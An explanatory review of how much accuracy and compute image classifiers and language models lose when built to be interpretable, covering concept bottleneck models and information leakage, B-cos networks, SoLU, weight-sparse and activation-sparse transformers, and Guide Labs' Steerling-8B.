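In 2026, the best image classifiers that base each decision on about five named concepts were three to seven percentage points less accurate than the black-box models from which researchers had built them. Making the concepts readable may reduce accuracy by more than this, because some of the remaining accuracy comes from information hidden in the concept scores. Several earlier designs seemed to lose less, but they relied even more on this hidden information. The loss also varies by task, and there was none for knee X-rays, where the concepts almost determine the answer.

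### From image to concepts to label

A concept bottleneck model turns an image into a short table of meaningful features and makes its prediction from that table. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, made such models from ordinary image networks. They resized one layer so that it had one number per concept, and trained each number to match people's labels for that concept. If g is the part of the network before this point and f is the part after it, the model computes

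ĉ = g(x), then ŷ = f(ĉ)

where x is the image, ĉ the predicted concepts and ŷ the predicted label. For a photograph of a crow, g should give "black wing" a high score, and f combines this with all the other scores to predict the species. Unlike a module network, a concept bottleneck model runs the same two steps on every image.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts:

- In independent training, g learns to predict the concepts from images, and f learns to predict the label from the true concepts. The two parts meet only after training, when f receives g's predictions.
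- In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions, including its mistakes.
- In joint training, both parts learn together to minimise (error in the label) + λ × (error in the concepts). With λ close to zero, the model becomes an ordinary network.

The models were tested on two tasks. One was to grade arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, with ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrow joint space. The other was to identify 200 species in CUB, a collection of 11,788 bird photographs, with 112 concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. The X-ray column shows the root mean square error, so lower is better.

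| Model | Knee X-rays, error in grade | Birds, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 76.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 75.7% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 80.1% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 82.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on X-rays, and the sequential model needed about a quarter of the data to match the standard network. On bird images, the joint model lost 2.4 percentage points of accuracy and the other two models lost more than six.

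One reason for the difference is that radiologists use the ten X-ray concepts to assign the grade. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* that a model given the true values of all ten concepts had an error of only 0.16. Most of the error on X-rays must therefore come from reading the image, which is just as hard for a standard network.

Concepts also helped when the test images differed from the training images. Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, so that each species always appeared in one kind of place in training and another in testing. The standard network's accuracy was 37.3%, and the joint bottleneck's was 51.8%. Many species share each concept, so a concept is less closely tied to one background than a species is.

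### Correcting a concept

A person can change a concept score and run the second part of the model again. For example, a radiologist who notices that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image can correct that score and get a new grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with true ones. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model was the most accurate once all ten were correct, probably because its second part had learned from true concepts.

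Corrections failed when training put too much weight on the label. A joint X-ray model with a λ of 0.01 became slightly less accurate when it received the true concepts. Corrections also didn't help the joint bird model, the most accurate of the three bottlenecks. Koh and colleagues suspected that this was partly because its scores had no fixed range, so the researchers had to choose values that stood for "yes" and "no". A version that passed probabilities to f responded better to corrections, but its accuracy was only 77.6%.

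### Missing concepts and leakage

If two images have the same concepts but different labels, a model that uses only the concepts must get one of them wrong. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) introduces a task where this loss is easy to calculate. The task has three unrelated yes-or-no concepts, each true half the time, and the label is "yes" if at least two are true.

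Suppose the concept list leaves out the third concept. When the other two are both true or both false, they determine the label. In the other half of cases, the label depends on the missing concept, so the model can only guess. Its accuracy can therefore be at most 75%, and its AUC at most 0.875. But a joint bottleneck model with only these two concepts reached an AUC of 0.999.

It could do this because its concept scores were soft, so they could take many values instead of just "yes" and "no". For example, a network could score a true concept 0.9 when the missing concept is also true and 0.8 when it is false. A reader would take both scores to mean "yes", but f can use the difference between them. Mahinpei and colleagues found that either score alone predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75.

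Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage about the label as

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

where I measures how much information one quantity gives about another, Cᵢ is the true concept, Ĉᵢ is its predicted score, and Y is the label. The inequality means that the score contains more information about the label than the concept itself does.

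Leakage can happen even if the concept predictor has never trained on the label. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a network to recognise two concepts in images of handwritten digits, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They then froze it and trained a second network to decide from its two scores whether a digit was odd or even, using only images of other digits. The true concepts were therefore always "no" and could support only 50% accuracy, but the second network reached 69%. The scores reflected how much each image looked like a 4 or a 5, which gave clues to which digit it was. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the accuracy above what the best possible model could achieve with the true concepts, which here is 19 points.

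Joint training can make the problem much worse. Margeloiu and colleagues trained X-ray models that each used only one concept. The jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 of the joint model with all ten concepts. When they replaced the predicted score with the concept's true value, the error was between 0.59 and 0.80. The predicted score evidently contained much of the information that should have been in the other nine concepts.

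Rounding every score to "yes" or "no" before f receives it limits how much information each concept can carry, though a long list of concepts can still carry a lot. According to *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), such hard concepts can't leak if the concept predictor is trained separately from the label. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless hard concepts can together reveal a lot about an image.

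### How much of the accuracy on birds comes from the concepts

A further problem with the bird concepts is that Koh and colleagues gave every photograph of a species the same concept labels, based on a majority vote. If most crows have black wings, every crow photograph is labelled "black wing", even if the wings are hidden. A network can therefore predict all the concepts correctly by recognising the species and then giving its usual attributes.

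Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that the species labels agreed with people's labels for individual photographs in only about 82% of cases, yet bottleneck models matched the species labels about 95% of the time. When the researchers trained classifiers on the labels for individual photographs, the best one identified only 37.5% of the birds correctly, far below the 70% or more that bottleneck models usually reach. The 37.5% figure isn't a strict upper limit, because a single online worker labelled each photograph and made mistakes.

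The audit included concept embedding models, which were designed to recover the lost accuracy. These models give each concept a vector as well as a visible score, so they can hold more information about the image. To measure how much of the accuracy the visible scores could explain, Saralajew and colleagues trained a new classifier on those scores alone.

| Model | Concept labels | Model's own accuracy | From visible scores | From rounded scores |
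|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint bottleneck | per species | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| Concept embeddings | per species | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| Joint bottleneck | per photograph | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| Concept embeddings | per photograph | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |

With species labels, the embeddings raised accuracy by 4.3 points, but the visible scores account for only 0.7 points of this. With labels for each photograph, the embedding model was 9.3 points more accurate than the ordinary bottleneck, although its visible scores were less informative. So most of the accuracy that the embeddings regained came from information that readers can't see in the scores. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) also found about twice as much leakage in a concept embedding model as in an ordinary bottleneck, though from a single training run.

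Rounding made little difference with species labels, because the pattern of "yes" and "no" can itself identify a species.

In a separate experiment, Saralajew and colleagues limited how much of the image each concept score could depend on. They again measured how well a simple classifier could identify the species from the scores.

| Area available to each score | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
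|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33×33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17×17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9×9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

With 33×33 patches, species accuracy fell by 29 points, to near the level achievable from the true concepts, while concept accuracy fell by only five points. Much of the information about species had evidently come from outside the small area where a person would look for the concept, though changing the image network may have had other effects.

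Even the small patches were often in the wrong place. For concepts about the body, the strongest response was near the body in only 18% of cases, and it was often on the head. A bird's head is a good clue to its species, and the species determined all the training labels. Training with labels for each photograph raised the figure to 46%. The training labels rewarded a correct result regardless of how the network got it, as also happens when modules take over each other's jobs.

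A bird classifier that really used only these 112 concepts would probably lose tens of points of accuracy, but most of that loss would come from the list being short and noisy rather than from the concepts being readable. Saralajew and colleagues also accept an argument by Espinosa Zarlenga that some leakage can be useful when the list is incomplete. They want researchers to identify where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts.

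### Concept lists written by language models

Longer lists are expensive if people have to label every image. Researchers therefore began using language models such as GPT-3 to list the visual features of each class. They then replaced the human labels with scores from a vision-language model, which measures how well a phrase matches an image.

The early results looked excellent. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) lists the accuracy of two of these systems on ImageNet, a standard test with photographs from 1,000 classes, as 71.95% for Label-free CBM and 83.97% for LaBo. The two systems used different image networks, so the scores don't show which had the better concepts.

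Tapli and colleagues also explain why such scores can be misleading. In many of these models, both steps are linear, which means that each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. If z is the list of image features, W_c turns it into concepts, and W_f turns the concepts into labels, then

W_f (W_c z) = (W_f W_c) z

The two steps are equivalent to a single step from features to labels. Suppose there are two features, a and b, and two meaningless "concepts", a + b and a − b. The final step can recover a as half the sum of the concepts and b as half their difference, so no information is lost, whatever the concepts are called.

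Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved a general version for concepts with random weights. If there are d features and k random concepts, the average squared error in reproducing a linear black-box classifier is at most

λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖²

when k is less than d, and zero otherwise. Here w is the list of the classifier's weights, and λ_max is the largest variance of the features in any direction. Each additional random concept lowers the limit by the same amount, until the bottleneck no longer restricts anything.

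Tapli and colleagues confirmed this on a 100-class version of ImageNet. Linear models scored over 85% even when their "concepts" were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law. They then added a non-linear layer before the concepts so that the two steps could no longer merge into one. With this layer, irrelevant concepts lowered accuracy by about 25 points, to roughly 60%. Guessing would give 1%, so the change reduced leakage without removing it.

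The non-linear model scored 82.27% with relevant concepts, compared with 91.30% for a classifier that used the image features directly. Training its final layer to imitate that classifier raised the score to 85.47%. With a newer image network, the best bottleneck reached 96.14%, only 0.42 percentage points below the direct classifier. Tapli and colleagues say that researchers still need to check models trained this way for leakage, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from readable concepts.

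### Five concepts per decision

Srivastava and colleagues tried to control leakage by limiting the number of effective concepts, which is the average number of concepts with a non-zero weight for each class. A limit of five also makes explanations short enough to read. Without such a limit, an explanation that shows only the top five concepts can be deceptive. When the researchers kept only the five largest weights for each class, 49% of Label-free CBM's decisions on birds changed, as did 81% of LaBo's.

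The VLG-CBM paper compared its system with Label-free CBM and with a layer of random concepts, limiting all three to an average of five concepts per class.

| Concepts | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 68.9% | 41.5% |
| Label-free CBM | 53.5% | 60.3% |
| VLG-CBM | 75.8% | 73.2% |

The limit made random concepts much worse than meaningful ones on ImageNet, but random concepts still outperformed Label-free CBM by 15 points on birds. The underlying image network had already learned to classify these species, so even random mixtures of its features contained a lot of information about them.

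VLG-CBM's high scores were also unreliable. It used an object detector to label the concepts, but searched for each concept only in photographs of the classes to which a language model had assigned it. A concept assigned to only one species therefore became almost another name for that species. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) replaced the concepts with random phrases such as "bird pizza", and the system still almost matched the black box with only one or two concepts per decision. When they made the detector search for every real concept in every photograph, accuracy with about five concepts was 69.1%.

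De Santis and colleagues then drew their concepts from patterns that a black-box network had already learned, instead of asking a language model what might be useful. They extracted these patterns with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds the black box's features from a small number of active units. GPT-4.1 named each unit based on images that activated it, and labelled up to about 1,000 images for that concept. The researchers trained a new bottleneck model, M-CBM, on these labels.

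They also changed how they count concepts, counting only how many it takes to cover 95% of the total contribution to a decision. A concept's contribution is the size of its score multiplied by its weight. A class can then have many concepts, provided only a few matter for any one image. The table gives accuracy when this count averages five.

| Task | Black box | M-CBM | Label-free CBM | M-CBM's loss |
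|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 76.67% | 73.70% | 58.08% | 3.0 points |
| Skin lesions | 79.37% | 72.75% | 61.44% | 6.6 points |
| ImageNet | 76.15% | 72.18% | 62.20% | 4.0 points |

This is the best recent evidence about the accuracy gap, because the black box and M-CBM use the same image network and the explanations stay short. Part of the improvement over earlier systems seems to come from readable concepts. On birds, M-CBM was more accurate with real concepts than with random words when it used three to five concepts per decision. With ten or more, real concepts and random words were about equally accurate, so a higher score at that level is weak evidence that the real concepts helped.

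Even with five concepts, random words did far better than guessing, so some leakage remains. The concept predictor is also still a black box. De Santis and colleagues say there is no systematic way to check whether it has learned a concept as intended or relies on something that merely occurs alongside it.

### Aligned weights instead of named concepts

Some interpretable image networks don't use a list of concepts at all. Rudin's example, described earlier, compares parts of a photograph with parts of training images. B-cos networks instead restrict the basic calculation in each layer. An ordinary unit multiplies its inputs x by its weights w and adds up the results, which gives

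‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two lists of numbers. The result can be large because the inputs are large, even if they don't resemble the weights. A B-cos unit fixes the length of w at one and raises the size of the cosine to a power B, while keeping its sign. With B = 2, a cosine of 0.9 becomes 0.81, but a cosine of 0.3 becomes 0.09. The unit can respond strongly only if its weights closely match the pattern in the input, so training pushes the weights towards patterns that people can recognise.

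For any one image, the whole network's calculation is equivalent to a single weighted sum of the pixels. Displaying these weights as a picture shows what contributed to the answer. The weights come from the calculation itself, so they don't have to be estimated afterwards.

*B-cos Networks* (2022) measured the effect of B on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Accuracy was 93.8% at its best and 92.4% at the strongest setting, while the explanations located the relevant part of the image better. Within this design, making explanations clearer therefore lowered accuracy by up to 1.4 percentage points.

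*B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) reports that a B-cos version of ResNet-152 reached 80.2% on ImageNet after long training. The black box in the previous table reached 76.15%, but it was a smaller network, ResNet-50, so the comparison doesn't show whether B-cos networks lose accuracy. B-cos networks also explain less than a concept model is meant to. The picture a B-cos network produces to explain its classification of a bird may highlight the wing, but a person still has to work out whether the colour, pattern or shape mattered, and there is no "black wing" score to correct.

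## What do language models lose when they are built to be interpretable?

The most readable language models so far need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and researchers have built only small ones. Other designs lose little or nothing by their developers' own measurements, but they make only part of the model's computation readable.

### Why ordinary language models are hard to read

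A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The models in this section are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, and each layer in turn reads from the list and adds to it. Attention layers copy information from one token to another. MLP layers process each token separately, using thousands of units called neurons.

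Many neurons in MLP layers respond to several unrelated things, which makes the layers harder to read than if each neuron stood for one thing. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a neuron that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and they seem to be especially common in language models.

The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a pattern across several neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to represent three topics:

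| Topic | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 |
| Law | 0 | 1 |
| Cooking | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Each neuron now responds to two topics, so neither neuron has a simple meaning. Later layers can still tell the topics apart if only one occurs at a time. But a French legal text produces (1, 1), which looks like a strong signal for cooking. The network gains an extra feature in exchange for occasional mistakes of this kind.

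If the hypothesis is right, a model with one feature per neuron must either drop some features or have more neurons. How much accuracy it loses then depends on what we hold equal when we compare it with an ordinary model. Researchers usually measure a language model's accuracy by its loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69. An interpretable model may have a higher loss than an ordinary model with the same number of weights, but match that model's loss if it has more weights. It may also need more compute (arithmetic to train or run it), even at the same size.

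### Softmax linear units

Elhage and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic, tried to discourage superposition by changing one function in the MLP layers. If x is the list of values that reaches a layer's neurons, their function returns

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

where softmax turns the list into positive weights that add up to one. A signal in a single neuron passes through almost unchanged, so (4, 0, 0, 0) stays close to (4, 0, 0, 0). A signal spread over four neurons shrinks, so (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). Training therefore has a reason to give each feature its own neuron.

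The new function made the neurons look much more interpretable, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. The loss was greater for larger models. Superposition would explain the loss, because the function suppresses features that share neurons.

The researchers recovered the lost performance by adding a step called LayerNorm after the new function. LayerNorm subtracts the average from a list of values and divides the result by the standard deviation. They then trained models with 10 million to 50 billion weights. Each performed about as well as an ordinary model within 5% of its size, and training was less than 1% slower. The revised design therefore lost almost no performance at equal size or equal compute.

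To test readability, some of the researchers looked at text that strongly activated a neuron, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They had one or two minutes to find a single rule that explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, they succeeded for about 60% of neurons with the new function and 35% without it. In the 50-billion-weight model, the figures were 42% and 33%. That difference is about five of the 60 neurons tested from each model, and could easily be due to chance.

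LayerNorm may also have restored the superposition. It turns both (2, 0, 2, 0) and (0.2, 0, 0.2, 0) into (1, −1, 1, −1), so it can enlarge a signal that the new function has made very small. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After LayerNorm, many more of its weak activations were unrelated to those words. This check was informal, but it suggests that some features had moved into small values where a reader wouldn't notice them, much as concept scores can leak information.

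Elhage and colleagues later lost confidence in their readability test, because a neuron can have one clear meaning when it is strongly active and several others when it is weakly active. Their results therefore don't show that a language model can become more readable without losing anything.

### Removing most of the connections

OpenAI researchers Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried a stricter constraint in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, setting almost all of a transformer's weights to zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so it has fewer ways to take part in unrelated computations, and a person can follow the connections one by one.

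Training begins with an ordinary dense model, in which almost no weights are zero. After each training step, the researchers keep the weights furthest from zero in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They keep fewer weights as the first half of training proceeds. A weight set to zero can return if a later update makes it large enough. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remains.

The models learned from 35 billion tokens of Python code written by larger language models. Ten billion of those tokens were deliberately simple and repetitive. Most models had eight layers and could read up to 256 tokens at once.

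Gao and colleagues then looked for the part of each model that performed a particular task. They wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. A node is a neuron or another single value that a layer reads, computes or writes, and an edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes. To find a small circuit, the researchers give each node a switch and train the switches to minimise

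(loss on the task) + λ × (number of nodes switched on)

Nodes that are switched off are held at their average value over the training text. The circuit has to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct continuation.

For a fair comparison, Gao and colleagues chose a sparse and a dense model that predicted Python code about equally well overall. For any given loss on the tasks, the sparse model's circuits had about one sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's. When they removed only the circuit for a task from a sparse model, the model did very badly on that task.

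### How a sparse model closes a string

In one task, the model has to finish a string in Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. After `print('hello`, for example, it should predict `')` and not `")`. The opening bracket and quotation mark together form one token. The circuit works in three steps:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron becomes positive for both `("` and `('`, so it detects an opening quotation mark. A second neuron becomes positive for `("` and negative for `('`, so it records which kind it was.
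2. A later attention layer uses the first neuron to find the opening token and copies the second neuron's value to the current position.
3. A positive value makes `")` more likely, and a negative value makes `')` more likely.

For `print('hello`, the attention layer finds `('` and copies a negative value, so the model predicts `')`. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its main components have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this task uses 9 of them.

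Another circuit let the researchers predict the model's mistakes. How a list should be closed depends on whether it is inside another list. To detect this, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far. If each bracket counts as one, a nested list with two opening brackets in 20 tokens gives 0.10, and a simple list with one in 20 gives 0.05. But a nested list with two in 100 tokens gives only 0.02, so the model should close it like a simple list. The full sparse model did fail on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

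These examples are easier than most. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits to study because they looked simple, and each took about a day to interpret. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and parts left out of the simplified description have another 1,217. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

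### The cost in compute

If the total number of weights is fixed, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Gao and colleagues found that a larger model with the same number of non-zero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better, because there are more places to put each connection. More training data improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

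A sparse model can make up for its lost accuracy by being larger, at least at the sizes tested. But it then needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as a dense model of similar ability.

Part of this inefficiency comes from the hardware. Graphics chips have special units for multiplying solid blocks of numbers, which on Nvidia's H100 are about 16 times as fast as the rest of the chip. These units are inefficient when the non-zero weights are scattered among zeros. Gao and colleagues expect better methods to make sparse models more efficient, but they don't think sparse models will ever match dense ones, even on specially designed chips. They also found it difficult to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

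Leo Gao, who led the project, calls the expense a "terrible cost" in *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. He accepts the drawback of having to train a new model because the circuits are so clean.

The researchers therefore also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They left the dense model unchanged and trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate the internal values of each model into those of the other. When they changed the value that represents the kind of quotation mark in a four-layer sparse model and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other kind. A second experiment worked less well. If this method scales, people could keep using the dense model, which needs less computation, though someone would still have to train the sparse one.

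### Are the small circuits faithful?

A small circuit might perform a task without showing how the full model performs it. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) reproduced the main results of Gao and colleagues, which supports their claim that the circuits are small. But Drori also presents evidence that the circuits don't reflect the model's true computations, which challenges their interpretation of the circuits.

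Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their test was imperfect. Fixing a node at its average value removes the variation that the rest of the model normally has to handle. A stricter test would replace the node's value with values it takes on other pieces of text, since the value of an irrelevant node shouldn't matter. In early experiments, this test was much harder for the circuits to pass.

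*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of circuits. It concludes that a large share of the weights in sparse models can be explained one by one. This share includes the zeros, which make up almost the entire model and need no explanation, but the paper also finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights are interpretable, far more than in dense models.

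Removing weights from an ordinary model after training may not have the same effect as building the model to be interpretable, though it would be simpler. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that removing weights from an image transformer made its weights more modular but not its computation.

Ordinary models may also be easier to study than researchers had assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that a model's behaviour can be described with as few MLP neurons as features from a sparse autoencoder, the tool M-CBM used to find its concepts. This would reduce the need to train models specially to be interpretable. However, a behaviour can depend on only a few neurons even if each also has several unrelated functions.

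### Fewer active neurons

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) left the connections dense but limited how many neurons can be active at once. They trained a five-layer model on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight with the largest values stay active for any token.

To measure readability, the researchers had the language model GPT-4o-mini describe what activates a neuron, then use that description to decide which of 20 new pieces of text would activate the neuron. Guessing gives a score of 0.5.

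| Model | Neurons per MLP layer | Limit on active neurons | Readability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, same loss | 1,024 | none | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width | 8,192 | none | 0.667 |
| Sparse Transformer | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

The comparison with the dense model of the same width shows that most of the improvement came from limiting activity, not from adding neurons. But the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons to match the smaller dense model's loss, so its MLP layers had about 21 million weights, compared with 2.6 million in the smaller model.

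The increase in compute is smaller. The model has to calculate the input to all 8,192 neurons to find the top eight, but it can then ignore the outputs of the others. By this count, its MLP layers need about four times as much arithmetic as those of the dense model with the same loss.

The researchers trained 35 models with different widths and limits. They found that the loss roughly followed

L = 1.696 × M^−0.038 × K^−0.015

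where K is the number of active neurons and M is the number of neurons per layer divided by 256. Reducing K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%. Making the layers about 2.3 times as wide brings it back down. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that interpretable models might not have to predict text less well, but they have tested the formula only on very small models and simple stories.

They also trained a dense layer to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each neuron in the dense layer combined the roles of about 150 sparse neurons, as the superposition hypothesis predicts.

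Small groups of neurons could often reproduce a prediction. For "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the full model gave "eat" a probability of 0.98. With only 11 neurons active, the model kept 95% of that probability. When the researchers removed those 11 and kept the rest, 20% of the probability remained, so the other neurons could partly reproduce the prediction. These circuits cover only the MLP layers, since the attention layers have no such limit.

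This model needs much less compute than the weight-sparse transformers to reach the same performance, but it is less readable. A person may know what each neuron responds to without being able to trace its many connections to the rest of the network.

### Experts with readable jobs

The experts in a mixture-of-experts model are small MLP layers, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Developers use this design because it can give better results with less computation. The modular structure itself therefore doesn't have to make a language model less accurate.

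*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) introduces MoE-X, whose router favours experts with more interpretable activity rather than selecting only for performance. Park, Ahn and colleagues also designed Monet to give each expert a single meaning. To measure how much accuracy these designs lose, researchers should compare them with an ordinary mixture-of-experts model given the same compute and data. A comparison with a dense model could hide the loss, because the expert structure already saves compute.

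Ordinary mixture-of-experts models may already be easier to interpret than dense ones. *The Expert Strikes Back* tested how well a concept can be detected from only a few neurons. In the experts, one neuron was often almost as good as many, while detection in dense models was much worse when limited to one. But Korznikov and colleagues cite evidence that the active units in mixture-of-experts models are still polysemantic. Both findings could be correct, because a neuron that reliably detects one concept may also respond to others that the test doesn't include.

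### Concept layers for text

Researchers have also added concept bottlenecks to language models. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) describes CB-LLM, which scores a text on a set of concepts and then uses a linear layer to classify the text from those scores. The paper reports that CB-LLM matches the accuracy of the corresponding black-box model on datasets with more than 500,000 texts. According to *Concept Layers* (2025), however, each CB-LLM works only for the task it was trained on and depends on another language model to supply its concepts.

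Generating text is harder, because no list of concepts covers everything that can affect the next word. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that CB-LLM adds a second pathway without named concepts. Training removes information about the named concepts from this pathway, but the pathway can still carry any other information. If such a model is as accurate as a black box, this may be because of the second pathway rather than the named concepts.

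### Steerling-8B

The largest language model with a concept layer is probably Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), which has 8 billion weights and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. It is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one. To label its training text with concepts, Guide Labs collected hundreds of millions of tags from documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and trained another model to apply them.

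The concept layer sits between the transformer and the final step that chooses a token. It splits the transformer's output into three parts and adds up their effects, so the score for each possible token is

score = (named concepts) + (unnamed concepts) + (remainder)

Suppose the token "artery" gets a score of 6, with 3 from named concepts such as medicine, 2.5 from unnamed concepts and 0.5 from the remainder. These parts add up exactly to the score, but a reader can explain only half of it. The transformer that produced these values is also still opaque, so the reader can see that the medicine concept raised the score but not why the transformer activated that concept.

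Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. We can't tell from this how much the concept layer lowers performance, because the models also differ in training data and compute, and other design differences could have raised or lowered the scores.

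The report's scaling experiments are more useful because they compare models with and without the concept layer. They cover a thousandfold range of compute and include both diffusion models and ordinary next-token models. Guide Labs says the layer lowers performance by a small amount that stays the same as models scale, and that larger models are easier to interpret by its own measures. The layer makes up 4% of Steerling-8B's weights, and this share should shrink in larger models.

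The claim that interpretable models trail ordinary ones by a fixed amount is uncertain for two reasons. Guide Labs describes the gap as a small shift in the exponents of its scaling laws. If these exponents relate loss to compute, even a fixed shift would make the gap change with scale. If they describe how best to divide compute between model size and data, this objection doesn't apply. Predictions from the small models also matched Steerling-8B's loss only to within 0.11, which is about ten times the typical difference between Anthropic's SoLU models and ordinary ones, so they can't rule out a small gap at 8 billion weights.

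These results come from the developer and have not been independently confirmed. Guide Labs released software for running the model but not the code for training it, which makes the scaling experiments hard for others to repeat. A forum commenter on *Steerling-8B* suggested, without offering a test, that training the model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if those concepts had no real effect on its decisions. The named concepts do contribute to the score by design, but each one may also contain information that its label doesn't describe.

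### Costs at the largest scale tested

The table compares the designs for which researchers have reported a cost in size or compute.

| Design | Largest scale | Reported cost | What remains hard to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoLU with LayerNorm | 50 billion weights | almost none at equal size or compute | more than half of the neurons, and features in small values |
| Weight-sparse transformer | tens of millions of non-zero weights | 100–1,000 times the compute for similar ability | many of the more complex circuits |
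| Sparse Transformer | five layers, 21 million MLP weights | eight times the MLP weights for the same loss | attention, and connections between neurons |
| Steerling-8B | 8 billion weights | small and fixed, according to its developer | the transformer before the concept layer, and unnamed concepts |

The amount of compute a design needs strongly affects whether developers adopt it. Elhage and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that the largest models already cost millions of dollars to train and companies would be reluctant to spend millions more for the same performance. At the lower end of the estimate for weight-sparse models, a training run that now costs $1 million would cost $100 million.
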